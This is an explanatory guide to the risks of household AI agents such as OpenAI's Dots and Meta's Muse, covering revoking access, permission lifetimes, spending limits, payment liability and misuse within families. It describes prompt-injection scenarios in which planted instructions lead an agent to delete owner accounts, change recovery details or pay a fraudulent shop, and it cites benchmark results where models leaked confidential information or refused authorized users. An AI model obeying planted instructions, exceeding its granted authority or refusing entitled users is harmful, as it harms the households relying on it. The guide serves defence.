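| A door code, user or mail-forwarding rule that the agent created | The lock or mail service stores it, separately from the agent's access | Look through the codes, users and rules one by one |

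The adults should pause the agent first, because this is quick and stops new actions while they do the rest. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says a user can pause a dot at any time. But a pause leaves the credentials in place, so the adults should next disconnect the password manager, and only then change passwords. If they change the passwords first, the agent can read or use the new ones too, much as LastPass's intruder got the replacement keys.

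The last row is the easiest to miss because the agent's own settings won't show it. They also won't show a new administrator account of the kind Stryker's intruders could have created.

### Why a new password may not be enough

Changing the email password may not stop the agent from reading the mail, because the agent uses a token instead of signing in. Some services cancel all existing tokens when the password changes, but others cancel only some or none. A family usually can't tell what its service does, so it should also remove the agent from the list of connected apps.

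Access may continue for a short time even after a household removes the agent. Services that use OAuth often issue a short-lived token, which opens the account, and a refresh token, which the software uses to get a new short-lived token when the old one expires. Removing the agent cancels the refresh token. But some services check only a short-lived token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been cancelled, so the last one they issued works until it expires.

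A family can often disconnect an agent through either the account's settings or the agent's own product. Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center* explains how to remove Manus, another AI agent, from a Facebook account, starting in the account's settings under "Your information and permissions". Quickchat AI sells chat agents to businesses, and its policy, *Meta Platform Data Deletion* (2026), lets customers disconnect in its own product or in Meta's settings. Disconnecting through the account is safer because the agent's company may hold a copy of the access token, and the copy is useless once the account provider cancels the token. Abacus AI, for example, lists encrypted access tokens among the data it may store.

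Browser sessions have to be ended separately. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, explains that a user approves a login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Clearing the site's cookies in the dot's cloud browser signs it out. This deletes only the dot's copy of the cookie, so if an intruder has already copied it, the website has to end the session. Xcelcor found instructions for disconnecting 1Password but no help page for ChatGPT's own password manager, so it could not explain how to remove a login saved there.

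### Permissions that a product won't let go

All of this assumes that the product lets users withdraw permission. Only six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly do, and two of those allow changes only between sessions, which is little help with an agent that works continuously. Two other proposed systems learn new permissions from what the user allows or denies, but the user can't prevent or reverse this learning. A parent who clicked "allow" in a hurry would have no obvious way to correct the mistake.

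These are mostly prototypes, and their designers may have left revocation for later. The commercial agents generally did better, but Michael and Roesner could find no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when someone reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or, where the computer allowed it, changing the computer's own settings.

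They ran these tests in late May and early June 2026, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has changed the design since. A family can test this or any other agent by giving it a folder with one unimportant file, withdrawing access, and then reopening the old session and asking for the file. The test is worth doing before connecting anything important, because the problem may not be rare. Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found missing or deceptive options for revocation.

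### How a family can lose the power to revoke

Every step so far requires an adult to sign in with at least as much authority as the agent has. If the agent can use the owner account, an adult may no longer be able to do that.

An agent that manages a door lock with the owner's login could receive a planted instruction to "remove unused accounts" and delete both adults' accounts. They could then no longer open the list of users, so they couldn't remove the agent or see who else has access. They might still be able to reset the lock by hand or convince the manufacturer that they own it, but both take time, and it is better to learn how before being locked out.

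The email account that receives password resets is harder to take back than a device with a reset button. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to change the email password and the recovery phone number. When an adult notices and tries to get back in, the mail service sends a code to the new number. If the adult then requests reset links for the lock, the bank and the password manager, those links go to the mailbox that the family can no longer open. The agent could cause the same trouble without an attacker, by mistakenly replacing the recovery number with one from an old email signature.

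The account that controls the agent needs the same protection, because that is where the pause button is. If the family's ChatGPT or Meta account sends its password reset links to a mailbox the agent can read, anyone who takes over that mailbox through the agent could also take over the agent's controls.

Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that Dots users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. But OpenAI's software enforces that limit, and the mail service would accept a new password from anyone signed in with enough authority. It is safer still to give the agent no login that can change the recovery details. One adult can keep the owner login outside any vault the agent uses, keep the second proof of identity on a phone the agent can't reach, and store printed recovery codes in a drawer. Signing in with them once a year, without the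 agent's help, would show whether they still work.

### What it costs to notice late

When harm builds up steadily, a household's exposure through a permission is

exposure = loss per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until access stops)

Grantham-Philips reports that Muse seemed to offer another of Robb's items for $100 less than the minimum he had set, and that Meta acknowledged the error. Suppose an agent selling an elderly parent's furniture makes this mistake on one sale every four hours, costing the family an average of $25 an hour. The figures below are also invented, except for the 24 hours.

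| | Hours until someone notices | Hours until access stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 24 | 1 | $625 |
| An alert for each accepted offer | 1 | 1 | $50 |
| The same alert, while everyone is asleep | 7 | 1 | $200 |

The 24-hour figure comes from Robb's sale. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells the Guardian's report, says that Robb received no notice of the deal and that the first message he wrote himself reached the buyer a day later. The figure is an upper limit because Grantham-Philips reports that Robb learned of the visit within a day.

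In this example, an alert saves $575, while a faster way to disconnect that cut the last hour to ten minutes would save about $21. But people have to read the alert, and they would soon ignore one sent for every message to every buyer, as they do other frequent prompts. The alert should also come from the selling site or the bank rather than the agent, which may describe its own actions wrongly, and the agent shouldn't be able to turn it off.

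The formula works badly when most of the harm happens at once. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in its whole transaction history in less than a second. If *L*₀ is the immediate loss and *r* the loss per hour, the exposure over *t* hours is *L*₀ + *r* × *t*. Alerts and quick revocation reduce only the second term. With Robb's address, all the loss was immediate, as it would be with a medical letter. In such cases, a family has to decide before it grants access, because an alert would arrive after the agent had read the letter.

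### What stays after access ends

Revoking an agent's authority doesn't take back a message that the recipient has already read. A file the agent has deleted permanently can be restored only from a backup that the agent couldn't reach. Money is sometimes easier to recover, through a refund. Whether data the agent has read stays outside the household depends on what the company that runs the agent keeps.

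OpenAI's Dots share memories with ChatGPT. Depending on the user's plan and region, these memories can draw on content from connected apps such as Gmail, though memory doesn't retain every detail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* pointed to the same practice when OpenAI launched an earlier agent. So if one adult connects Gmail in January and disconnects it in June, the dot may still have the date of a hospital appointment. The adult can't check, because users can't currently view, change or delete a dot's individual memories, according to Xcelcor. Turning Memory off in ChatGPT stops the sharing but doesn't erase what the dot already has. Users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, though their rights vary by country, Grantham-Philips reports.

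Deletion can also take time. Rojas (2026) reports in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary can last up to 30 days after the user deletes the conversation it came from. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety. Both periods apply to ordinary chats, and OpenAI may treat a dot's records differently.

Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and some other information. It says that what Muse learns stays secure for each user, but that assurance covers only what stays inside Muse. Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that researchers got access in October to 6,800 Muse conversations that users had shared, some containing internal company documents, and that Meta suspended the sharing feature. The suspension prevents new leaks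 of that kind, but Meta can't retrieve copies that people have already made.

Training is the most permanent use of a family's data. Deleting an account's data generally doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, according to Terms.Law, a legal information site. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI's setting "Improve the model for everyone" covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps. A family that objects to this should turn the setting off before connecting its email, since turning it off later may protect only data collected after that.

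### Should permissions run out on their own?

Revocation depends on somebody remembering to do it. Muse's low retention suggests that many people have stopped using an agent and forgotten about it, although some of them probably never connected much to it. Permissions that expire would end a forgotten agent's access without anyone having to revoke it.

Android already withdraws a phone app's sensitive permissions if someone hasn't used it for a few months, and the app has to ask again when the person comes back. This is nearly painless because it affects only apps that people have stopped using. The rule would need some changes for agents. An agent that checks the mail every hour never looks unused, so the clock should measure the time since a person last gave it work or looked at its results. Android's reset also covers only permissions on the phone, so it wouldn't revoke a token that the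 agent's company holds in the cloud.

Regulators tried a stricter rule for open banking, which lets another company's app, such as a budgeting tool, read a customer's bank account. Under European rules, which Britain shared, the app lost access unless the customer proved their identity to the bank again at regular intervals. App companies complained that many customers dropped out at this step. British regulators then ended the repeated sign-in at the bank and let customers confirm in the app that they still wanted the connection. The EU kept the sign-in but lengthened the interval.

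The drop-out is hard to interpret. Some of those customers had presumably lost interest in the app, in which case the rule worked as intended, and the companies reporting the problem had a stake in keeping them. But others wanted the app and gave up at the bank's login page, so they lost a service they used, with little gain in safety. Renewing a home agent's permission should probably take one question that a person can answer in a few seconds, and the permission should still end by default if nobody answers.

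How often to ask depends on the risk. Let *c* be the burden of one renewal, *R* the expected loss per year from a permission that nobody needs any more, and *T* the permission's lifetime in years. Suppose that once a year, at an unpredictable moment, the family stops needing the permission and forgets to withdraw it. It then lasts another *T*/2 on average, so the yearly burden is

*c*/*T* + *R* × *T*/2

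If each renewal takes $0.50 of someone's time and an idle permission carries a risk of $20 a year, monthly renewal costs the family about $6.80 a year, quarterly renewal $4.50 and yearly renewal $10.50. The best lifetime in years is √(2*c*/*R*), where *c* is the cost of a renewal and *R* is the yearly risk, which gives about 82 days here. Because of the square root, a permission a hundred times as risky should last about a tenth as long, or eight days.

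This leaves out the harm done when a useful permission expires at the wrong moment. If the agent's power to close the water valve expires during a holiday, a leak could do far more damage than the expiry prevents. That permission should last until someone withdraws it, and the household should test the valve every year as a reminder that the permission exists. The lifetimes below follow the same reasoning, but they are judgments that nobody has tested on households.

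| Power | Lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the router or door lock | One supervised session | High risk, and the family rarely needs them |
| A signed-in session on a website | Until the task is done | The agent has the same access as the account holder |
| Answering buyers about something for sale | Until the sale, or one week | Strangers write to it, and the job has a natural end |
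| Reading bank transactions | One month | The agent can copy the whole history at once, but later entries are still worth protecting |
| Reading the separate mailbox for school and utility messages | Three months | Moderate risk and regular use |
| Turning the heating up or down within set limits | One year, or three months after anyone last used the agent | Low risk, and easy to reverse |
| Closing the water valve after a leak alarm | No automatic end, with a yearly test | A lapse could do more harm than a mistake |
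| The owner account and the recovery email | Never granted | The family might be unable to remove the agent |

Short permission lifetimes don't help much if people renew everything without looking. A renewal screen could show when the agent last used each permission and for what, so that an adult sees "Bank transactions: last used in August" next to the renewal button. The approval should also happen somewhere the agent can't press the button itself, because otherwise it could renew its own permissions indefinitely.

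## How should an agent's power to spend be limited?

Like other permissions, permission to spend money can have an end date, but it can also have a dollar limit, so a family can work out how much it could lose before it lets an agent buy anything. Different payment tools stop different failures: a stolen card number, a payment to the wrong merchant, a wrong amount, or a purchase the family never wanted.

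### A card number for one purchase

Suppose an adult asks Muse to buy a $48 printer cartridge. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's wallet. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of the purchase. The adult has 30 minutes to approve it with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. Link then issues a card number that works once. If shipping raises the total to $55, the agent has to ask again. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, so Muse can pay them without a new card number. Stripe says the user still approves every total.

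A thief who copies the card number after the sale can't use it, and a merchant shouldn't be able to charge more than the adult approved. The card does much less to prevent the agent from buying the wrong thing. Link tells users that they are approving only the amount and are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The agent also writes the description that the adult reads and, for card purchases, supplies the merchant's name, so an agent that has been tricked could present a fraudulent shop as one that sells printer ink.

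OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet opened on November 13 to US subscribers on the Pro plan. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user approves a purchase by reviewing the items and the selected card as well as the total, and then passing a security check. The card network then supplies a payment token in place of the real card details. Seeing the items gives an adult a chance to notice the wrong cartridge, although people often approve requests without reading them.

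### Tokens, signed records and bank mandates

A payment token can have narrower limits than an ordinary card number. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes credentials restricted by amount, currency and merchant. At checkouts that accept Link's own tokens, Link identifies the seller, so a tricked agent can't disguise the merchant by giving a different name. A Visa executive told AARP in 2025, for *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, that only the agent holding a Visa token can use it. A thief would therefore have to control the agent as well as steal the token. Even with these limits, an authorized agent can buy the wrong item from an approved merchant.

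Signed records are a way to prove what the user asked for. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains how Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this. An "Intent Mandate" records the instruction, such as "a child's winter coat, under $80, returnable". A "Cart Mandate" records the exact purchase, which either the user approves or the agent makes within the instruction. Both are digitally signed, so any later change to the price limit would leave evidence. The payment software can block a $95 coat if it compares the two records before paying, but a check after payment can only help settle the dispute.

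Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and announced in March 2026, similarly links a user's identity and instruction to what the agent did. Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April, and the specification is still in development.

A signed instruction protects people only as well as they wrote it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by another US law firm, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference. The passenger has only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, but the record would show that the agent followed its instructions.

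In Britain, the bank enforces the limits on variable recurring payments. The customer signs in to the bank and agrees to a mandate that sets a maximum for each payment, a maximum for a period such as a month, and usually a payee and an end date. A company can then request payments without asking the customer each time, and the bank refuses any that exceed either maximum. So far, people have mostly used these mandates to move money between their own accounts, and using them to pay businesses is newer.

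| Mechanism | Theft of the card number | Wrong merchant | Wrong amount | Unwanted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time card | Stops reuse | Stops it only if the card is locked to the true merchant | Stops charges above the approved total | Only if the person notices |
| Token tied to an agent and merchant | Makes a stolen token nearly useless | Stops it | Stops it if the token has a cap | Doesn't stop it |
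| Signed record | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if software checks before paying | Stops it if software checks before paying | Helps only if the instruction ruled it out |
| Bank mandate | No card number to steal | Stops it if the mandate names the payee | Stops payments above the caps | Doesn't stop it |

The last column is the weakest because the software has no information about what a family wants beyond what someone has given it. For those purchases, a household has to rely on a limit on total spending.

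### The most a household could lose

Suppose the household lets its agent spend up to $60 per purchase and $300 per calendar month without approval at a supermarket, a pharmacy and a school-uniform shop.

The $60 limit on each order doesn't cap the total loss. If a fault made the agent place an order every ten minutes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., it would place 48 orders and could spend $2,880. The monthly limit stops it at $300, after five orders of $60. But on the last night of the month, the limit resets at midnight and the agent can spend another $300. Applying the $300 limit to any 30 consecutive days would prevent this.

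More generally, let *P* be the limit per purchase, *M* the monthly limit, *n* the number of purchases before someone stops the agent, and *k* the number of calendar months in which those purchases fall. The loss can't exceed the smaller of *n* × *P* and *k* × *M*. With a monthly limit of $300, the loss could reach $900 if nobody checks for three calendar months, unless the permission expires first.

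Small purchases are harder to notice. The same $300 could pay for 15 orders of $20 or 300 orders of $1, all well under the limit per purchase. A bank alert for purchases above $25 would miss every one. Alerts when the running total reaches, say, $100 and $200 would warn the household without a message for each order. A daily limit of $60 would also hold the loss in the overnight example to $120, with $60 spent on each side of midnight.

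The list of merchants affects how much of the $300 the family can recover, although it doesn't reduce the $300 itself. The uniform shop will probably take back an unworn sweater. A supermarket that sells gift cards is riskier, because a tricked agent could buy them and send the codes to a thief. Listing an online marketplace hardly limits the agent, since it can then buy from thousands of sellers.

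Households can't yet set all these limits in the main products. Link caps spending per purchase, per day and per 30 days, and says users can't raise those caps. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises approving a budget and letting the agent handle the rest, but according to Link's help pages, every purchase still requires a biometric check. Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight payment disputes, reports in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI plans spending limits and advance approval for ChatGPT Wallet but has given no date.

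In the meantime, a family could give the agent a prepaid card with $300 on it and automatic top-ups turned off, if the agent's wallet accepts one. A credit card gives the family more ways to dispute a purchase than a prepaid card does, as the next part explains. Some banks offer virtual card numbers with their own caps on a credit card account, which would limit the agent's spending and keep those ways to dispute a purchase.

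### Who pays when the agent buys wrongly?

American law protects people well when a thief uses their account, but less so when they gave the spender permission. Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, and *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) explains its liability limits. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. After that, the maximum rises to $500. If the customer hasn't told the bank within 60 days after it sent a statement showing the first unauthorized payment, they may owe an unlimited amount for later ones. For credit cards, the legal maximum is $50. Card networks also promise "zero liability" for unauthorized purchases, subject to conditions.

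All these protections apply only if the payment is unauthorized. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addresses borrowed cards in its official comments on Regulation E (*§ 1005.2 Definitions*). If a customer gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, a card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds that permission, the customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, but the company that runs it is an organization.

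Lawyers disagree about how much this leaves open. Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, writing for banks, treats the question as open and adds that a transfer is unauthorized only if the customer also gets no benefit from it. If an agent orders 260 chicken nuggets and the restaurant delivers them, the family has arguably benefited. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026, and no court seems to have settled the matter. A household should plan on Goodwin's reading, because under that reading it bears the loss.

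Prompt injection is harder still. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treats a payment as unauthorized if a hacker stole the account access from a company the customer had shared it with. This rule would probably cover a thief who stole the token that controls Muse, which Patrick Wardle showed was possible before Meta fixed the flaw. But when an agent follows an instruction planted in an email, the family's own agent makes the payment with permission the family gave it. Neither the regulation nor the FAQs address that case.

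| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen card details | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it in time | The bank or merchant, above $50 at most |
| The agent chose the wrong item | Probably the customer | Often the customer, but the merchant if the goods were not as agreed |
| The agent followed a planted instruction | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Goodwin explains that the law counts a credit card purchase as authorized even if the buyer had only "apparent" authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions. But credit cards also let the customer dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. This helps if the shop sent the wrong cartridge, but not much if the agent ordered the wrong one.

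Companies have meanwhile set their own rules for who is responsible for an agent's purchases. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions of the company whose agent pays. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), connecting an agent to Link authorizes its purchases even if the user didn't intend them or the agent hallucinated, unless Stripe's own technical error caused them. These rules can't take away rights that Regulation E gives, but those rights may not apply if a court decides that connecting the agent was real authorization.

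A spending limit might give users legal grounds to undo an agent's overspending. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* discusses a law, in force across most of the United States, under which an agent's contracts can bind its user. If a shop has agreed to check purchases against a spending limit and fails to do so, the user may be able to reverse the spending above that limit. A limit that exists only in the agent's settings may not count, because the shop never agreed to it.

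The dispute between the user and the agent's company is the least settled. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A family should therefore save its original instruction and a screenshot of the approval screen for any expensive purchase.

### What purchase guarantees cover

Link offers its own refunds of up to $500 per transaction if the customer asks within 120 days. These can cover duplicate charges, fraud, charges made after the user disconnected the agent, and purchases that went through without biometric approval. Link excludes purchases in which the agent picked a different product or merchant than the user intended, and refers those customers to the agent's company. It also tells customers to try the merchant first, so a family that receives the wrong cartridge might have to contact the merchant, Link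 and the agent's company.

Muse users may get more. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* lists these ceilings for eligible purchases.

| Protection | Maximum per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 |
| No-fee returns | $250 |
| Price protection | $500 |
| Refund guarantee, for Muse purchases only | $1,000 |

The average Muse purchase is far below $1,000, so the exclusions probably matter more than the ceilings. According to Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*, the $1,000 guarantee excludes tickets, perishable goods, software, used items, professional services and shipping charges, so it wouldn't cover the impossible flight connection or a delivery of 260 chicken nuggets. Eligibility also depends on the merchant, so a purchase made with Link may not qualify.

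A household's own card may protect it better, but the wallet can interfere with that protection. Under Stripe's terms, Link sometimes pays the merchant through a separate payment method and then charges the user, who loses the original card's benefits and rewards for that purchase. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises to preserve existing card protections for eligible disputes. Its example is a defective item, so a refund for a working item that nobody wanted depends on the shop's returns policy.

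### Britain and the European Union

Someone in Britain or the EU can usually return an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so many of an agent's mistakes cost little to fix, whether or not the purchase was legally authorized. The main exceptions include perishable food, custom-made goods, and hotel rooms or events booked for a particular date, where mistakes are also expensive.

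British payment law treats a payment as authorized if the customer consented in the way they had agreed with the payment provider. The provider usually bears the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. As in the United States, it is unclear whether a customer who lets an agent shop has consented to a purchase outside its instructions. The Treasury asked in July 2026 whether the rules should change for agents, in a consultation that closed on October 6. It had not published a response by mid-November, Chargeflow reports.

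On November 11, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for agents that make contracts for consumers. Users could choose to confirm every contract, only those meeting criteria such as a price threshold, or none. They would keep their consumer rights even if they chose none. Whatever the setting, an agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment for recommending a purchase and get the user's confirmation. That would help with unwanted purchases that spending limits miss because the agent stays within budget but favors the shop that pays its provider. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, and would apply 12 months after taking effect.

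### Why bank transfers need stricter limits

Card networks have rules for reversing payments, and the merchant has to answer a dispute. Bank transfers usually have no such process, and a scammer can move the money on within minutes. Suppose an agent pays $900 to a fake plumber. The family could dispute a credit card charge because nobody did the work, but if the agent sent a transfer, they would have to persuade the bank that the payment was unauthorized, even though they had given the agent access.

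American wire transfers are riskier still, because Regulation E doesn't cover them. Goodwin explains that the customer generally bears the loss from an unauthorized wire if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. Regulation E usually covers payments between individuals through a banking app. It protects someone whose login a thief has stolen, but may not protect someone whose agent sent the money.

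In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent surprised a journalist by spending $31 on a dozen eggs. Later that year, in July, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse "high-risk tasks such as bank transfers", AARP reports. Users of OpenAI's newer Dots have to take over to transfer money themselves.

As with account recovery, it is safer to give the agent no login that can send transfers than to rely on the agent's own limits. The agent can read a bill, check the account number against last month's and prepare the payment details, and an adult can then send the payment from the bank's app. For a regular bill such as electricity, the adult can set up a payment directly with the company or, where banks offer it, a mandate with a named payee and a cap. If the bill is usually $120, a cap of $150 allows for a higher bill in a cold month, and a mistaken demand for $1,200 will fail even if nobody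 notices it.

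## Who in the household may grant authority, and over whom?

Spending caps and approval prompts protect the person who sets them, and in many homes one person sets up the technology for everyone. That person can connect an agent to a camera that films the whole family, a lock they all use and a card on a joint account. Only the person holding the phone has to approve these connections.

### The person who installs the devices

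In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people's experience of sharing a smart home. According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), they found that the technology reproduced the household's existing power relations, and that the person who pushed for it got more access than the others. Many of the tensions were minor. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) mentions roommates who set the temperature through an app the others didn't use, and siblings who locked each other's media accounts as a punishment.

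Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the person who adds new functions the "pilot" and everyone else "passengers". This division can arise without planning, because whoever plugs in a camera creates the account, which comes with administrator rights. One participant in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, said their father had bought the family's cameras and was the only administrator. He alone could delete or share recordings, and he saw this as his right as head of the family.

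An agent could widen the gap, because a passenger can usually turn down a thermostat by hand but may never see the instructions somebody else has given an agent. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) tested a prototype with multi-user controls in seven households for a month and found that social norms mattered as well as settings. Norms work best in homes where people get along, and a bad setting also does the least harm there.

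### What people would let a spouse, child or guest do

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each respondent considered one of 22 powers, such as watching live video or ordering goods by voice, and said whether each of six kinds of people should have it always, sometimes or never. The administrative powers in the last column include adding users, connecting devices and installing updates.

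| Person | "Always", averaged over all powers | "Always", for administrative powers |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% | 89.7% |
| Teenager, aged 16 | Not given | 39.7% |
| Visiting relative | 18.1% | Under 20% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% | Under 20% |
| Child, aged 8 | 8.3% | Under 20% |
| Neighbor | 0.7% | Under 20% |

People trusted a spouse with nearly everything except deleting the door lock's activity log. Only 68.4% would always let a spouse delete it, and more than three-quarters would never let anyone else do so. So a fair number of people want a record that even a spouse can't erase.

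Only about 19 people answered for each power, so the 5.3% who would always let a teenager order online were probably one person. Participants also imagined themselves granting access, and the survey did not cover how the spouse or the babysitter would feel about being on camera. Trust in an imagined spouse is also weak evidence about marriages where trust has broken down.

The answers differed a lot between powers on the same device. On average across the six relationships, 32.5% of respondents would never let the other person play music on a voice assistant, and 59.7% would never let them use it to order online. But *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes finer controls, found that platforms at the time mostly gave a user full control or none.

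For guests, the job they were there to do mattered more than how close they were to the household. A third of participants would never let a babysitter watch live video, compared with 57.1% for a visiting relative. The difference arose because a babysitter might need the video to look after the child. That need ends when the parents come home, but guest access often outlasts the visit. In *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024), 118 of 149 people had given every visitor their Wi-Fi password and never changed it afterward. Some locks offer guest access that expires automatically, which an adult can set up in a minute without giving an agent the power to add users.

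### A teenager asks the agent

A teenager might ask the agent to unlock the front door and buy a $40 game. In a survey by He and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of respondents would sometimes let a 16-year-old order online, and many of them mentioned supervision or limits on what the teenager could buy. A household can set such limits with a budget, but it is harder for the agent to know who is asking.

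Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers train models to serve one user. When several people share an agent, the software typically puts a name in front of each message and passes them all to the model as a single user's text. The researchers tested 26 models in simulated workplaces, where each model had to give confidential information to authorized people and refuse everyone else, including some who falsely claimed to have permission.

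| Model | Privacy score: withheld information from unauthorized people | Utility score: helped authorized people |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |

Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, and a teenager could easily keep asking for ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol protected private information partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. In a home, an agent that did this would refuse to open the door for its owner. Newer models may do better, and offices have clearer ranks than families do.

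In the access-control scenario in *Harness-MU* (2026), the system determines which users are authorized and passes this to the model, which plans only how to respond to each user. A home agent's permission checker could similarly identify people by the account or phone that sent the request, and check what they may do before attaching any credential. A request from a teenager's account would then carry only the teenager's authority, even though the agent also holds the adults' logins. Voice requests through the kitchen speaker could control only the lights and music, because anyone could be speaking.

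For the door, the teenager is better off with a personal entry code. It still works when the agent is down, and an adult can cancel it without changing anyone else's. For purchases, the adults could allow $30 a month and require approval on one of their phones for anything above that.

An agent that enforces screen time on a teenager's laptop may also be able to read the teenager's messages to a friend, who never agreed to that. Parents generally have legal authority over a minor, but it usually ends at 18, so the agent's access needs an end date no later than that. Telling the teenager what the agent can see would let them object before then.

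### When one partner uses the agent against the other

*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports a survey of 175 professionals at German women's shelters and counseling services. They estimated that about half the women they had seen in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. For every 100 consultations about such abuse, they mentioned abusers signing in to a woman's accounts or using her phone 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times and secretly installed monitoring apps 2.8 times. These figures aren't percentages, because one consultation could involve several methods. Professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond, but that doesn't easily explain why account and phone access came up so much more often than trackers or monitoring apps. The most common single method was linking the woman's messaging app to the abuser's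 own computer, an ordinary feature that takes moments to set up.

An agent's ordinary features can also be used to spy on someone at home. *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a Washington State case in which a man who had moved out allegedly tracked his wife's card purchases and knew from them that she was out of town. The next month, he allegedly connected to an Alexa device in her house through "Drop In", a feature that lets a remote user listen, and changed her email password. A court had already ordered him not to contact her. An appeals court upheld a five-year protection order in November 2026, but its opinion doesn't establish how he still had access to the device.

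An agent connected to the camera, the family's shared locations and the joint card could watch all three all day and send one partner a summary of where the other went, who visited and what they bought. Without the agent, that partner would have to check each one himself. Each permission also has an innocent use. There seem to be no published cases of a home agent being used this way, but Muse and Dots are only a few months old, and a victim might not know they were being monitored.

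Separate accounts help because an agent that one adult connects can't use its own credentials to read the other's mail. They don't stop someone who knows the other's password or picks up an unlocked phone, and the German figures suggest that people usually get access this way. The cameras and the joint card also remain shared.

A log of the agent's actions that both adults can see and neither can delete might expose secret monitoring, for example by showing that the agent checked the hall camera forty times in one day. It would not stop a partner from openly demanding to know where the other is. A log can also harm the person it should protect if it shows that she searched for a shelter. It should therefore cover the agent's use of shared devices, while each adult's own requests stay private.

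Someone in this position may also need to ignore the usual advice to disconnect an agent quickly. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* reports the Coalition Against Stalkerware's warning that an abuser may notice when monitoring software disappears and become more violent, and that deleting it destroys evidence. The coalition recommends making a safety plan first. Asking the household's agent for help with the plan is a bad idea because the abuser may be able to read the conversation, and the answers may be poor. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four AI models, two of them built to address partner violence, in which 60% of answers about technology-enabled abuse lacked critical safety warnings.

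### A legal way to remove one person

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) lets a survivor ask the company behind a connected device to end an abuser's access. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. Within two business days, the company must either end the access or explain how to reset the device without a password. The company can't require the other person's approval or tell them that their access has ended. An analysis for the California State Assembly compares the bill to a 2022 federal law that lets survivors separate their phone line from an abuser's contract.

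The survivor needs evidence such as a police report, a protective order or a social worker's signed statement, but not a conviction. They must also show exclusive legal possession or control of the device. For its *California Device Protection Request*, Amazon asks for a document such as a divorce decree or restraining order. This requirement would have suited the woman in Washington if she had lived in California, but it rules out many people who still live with the abuser.

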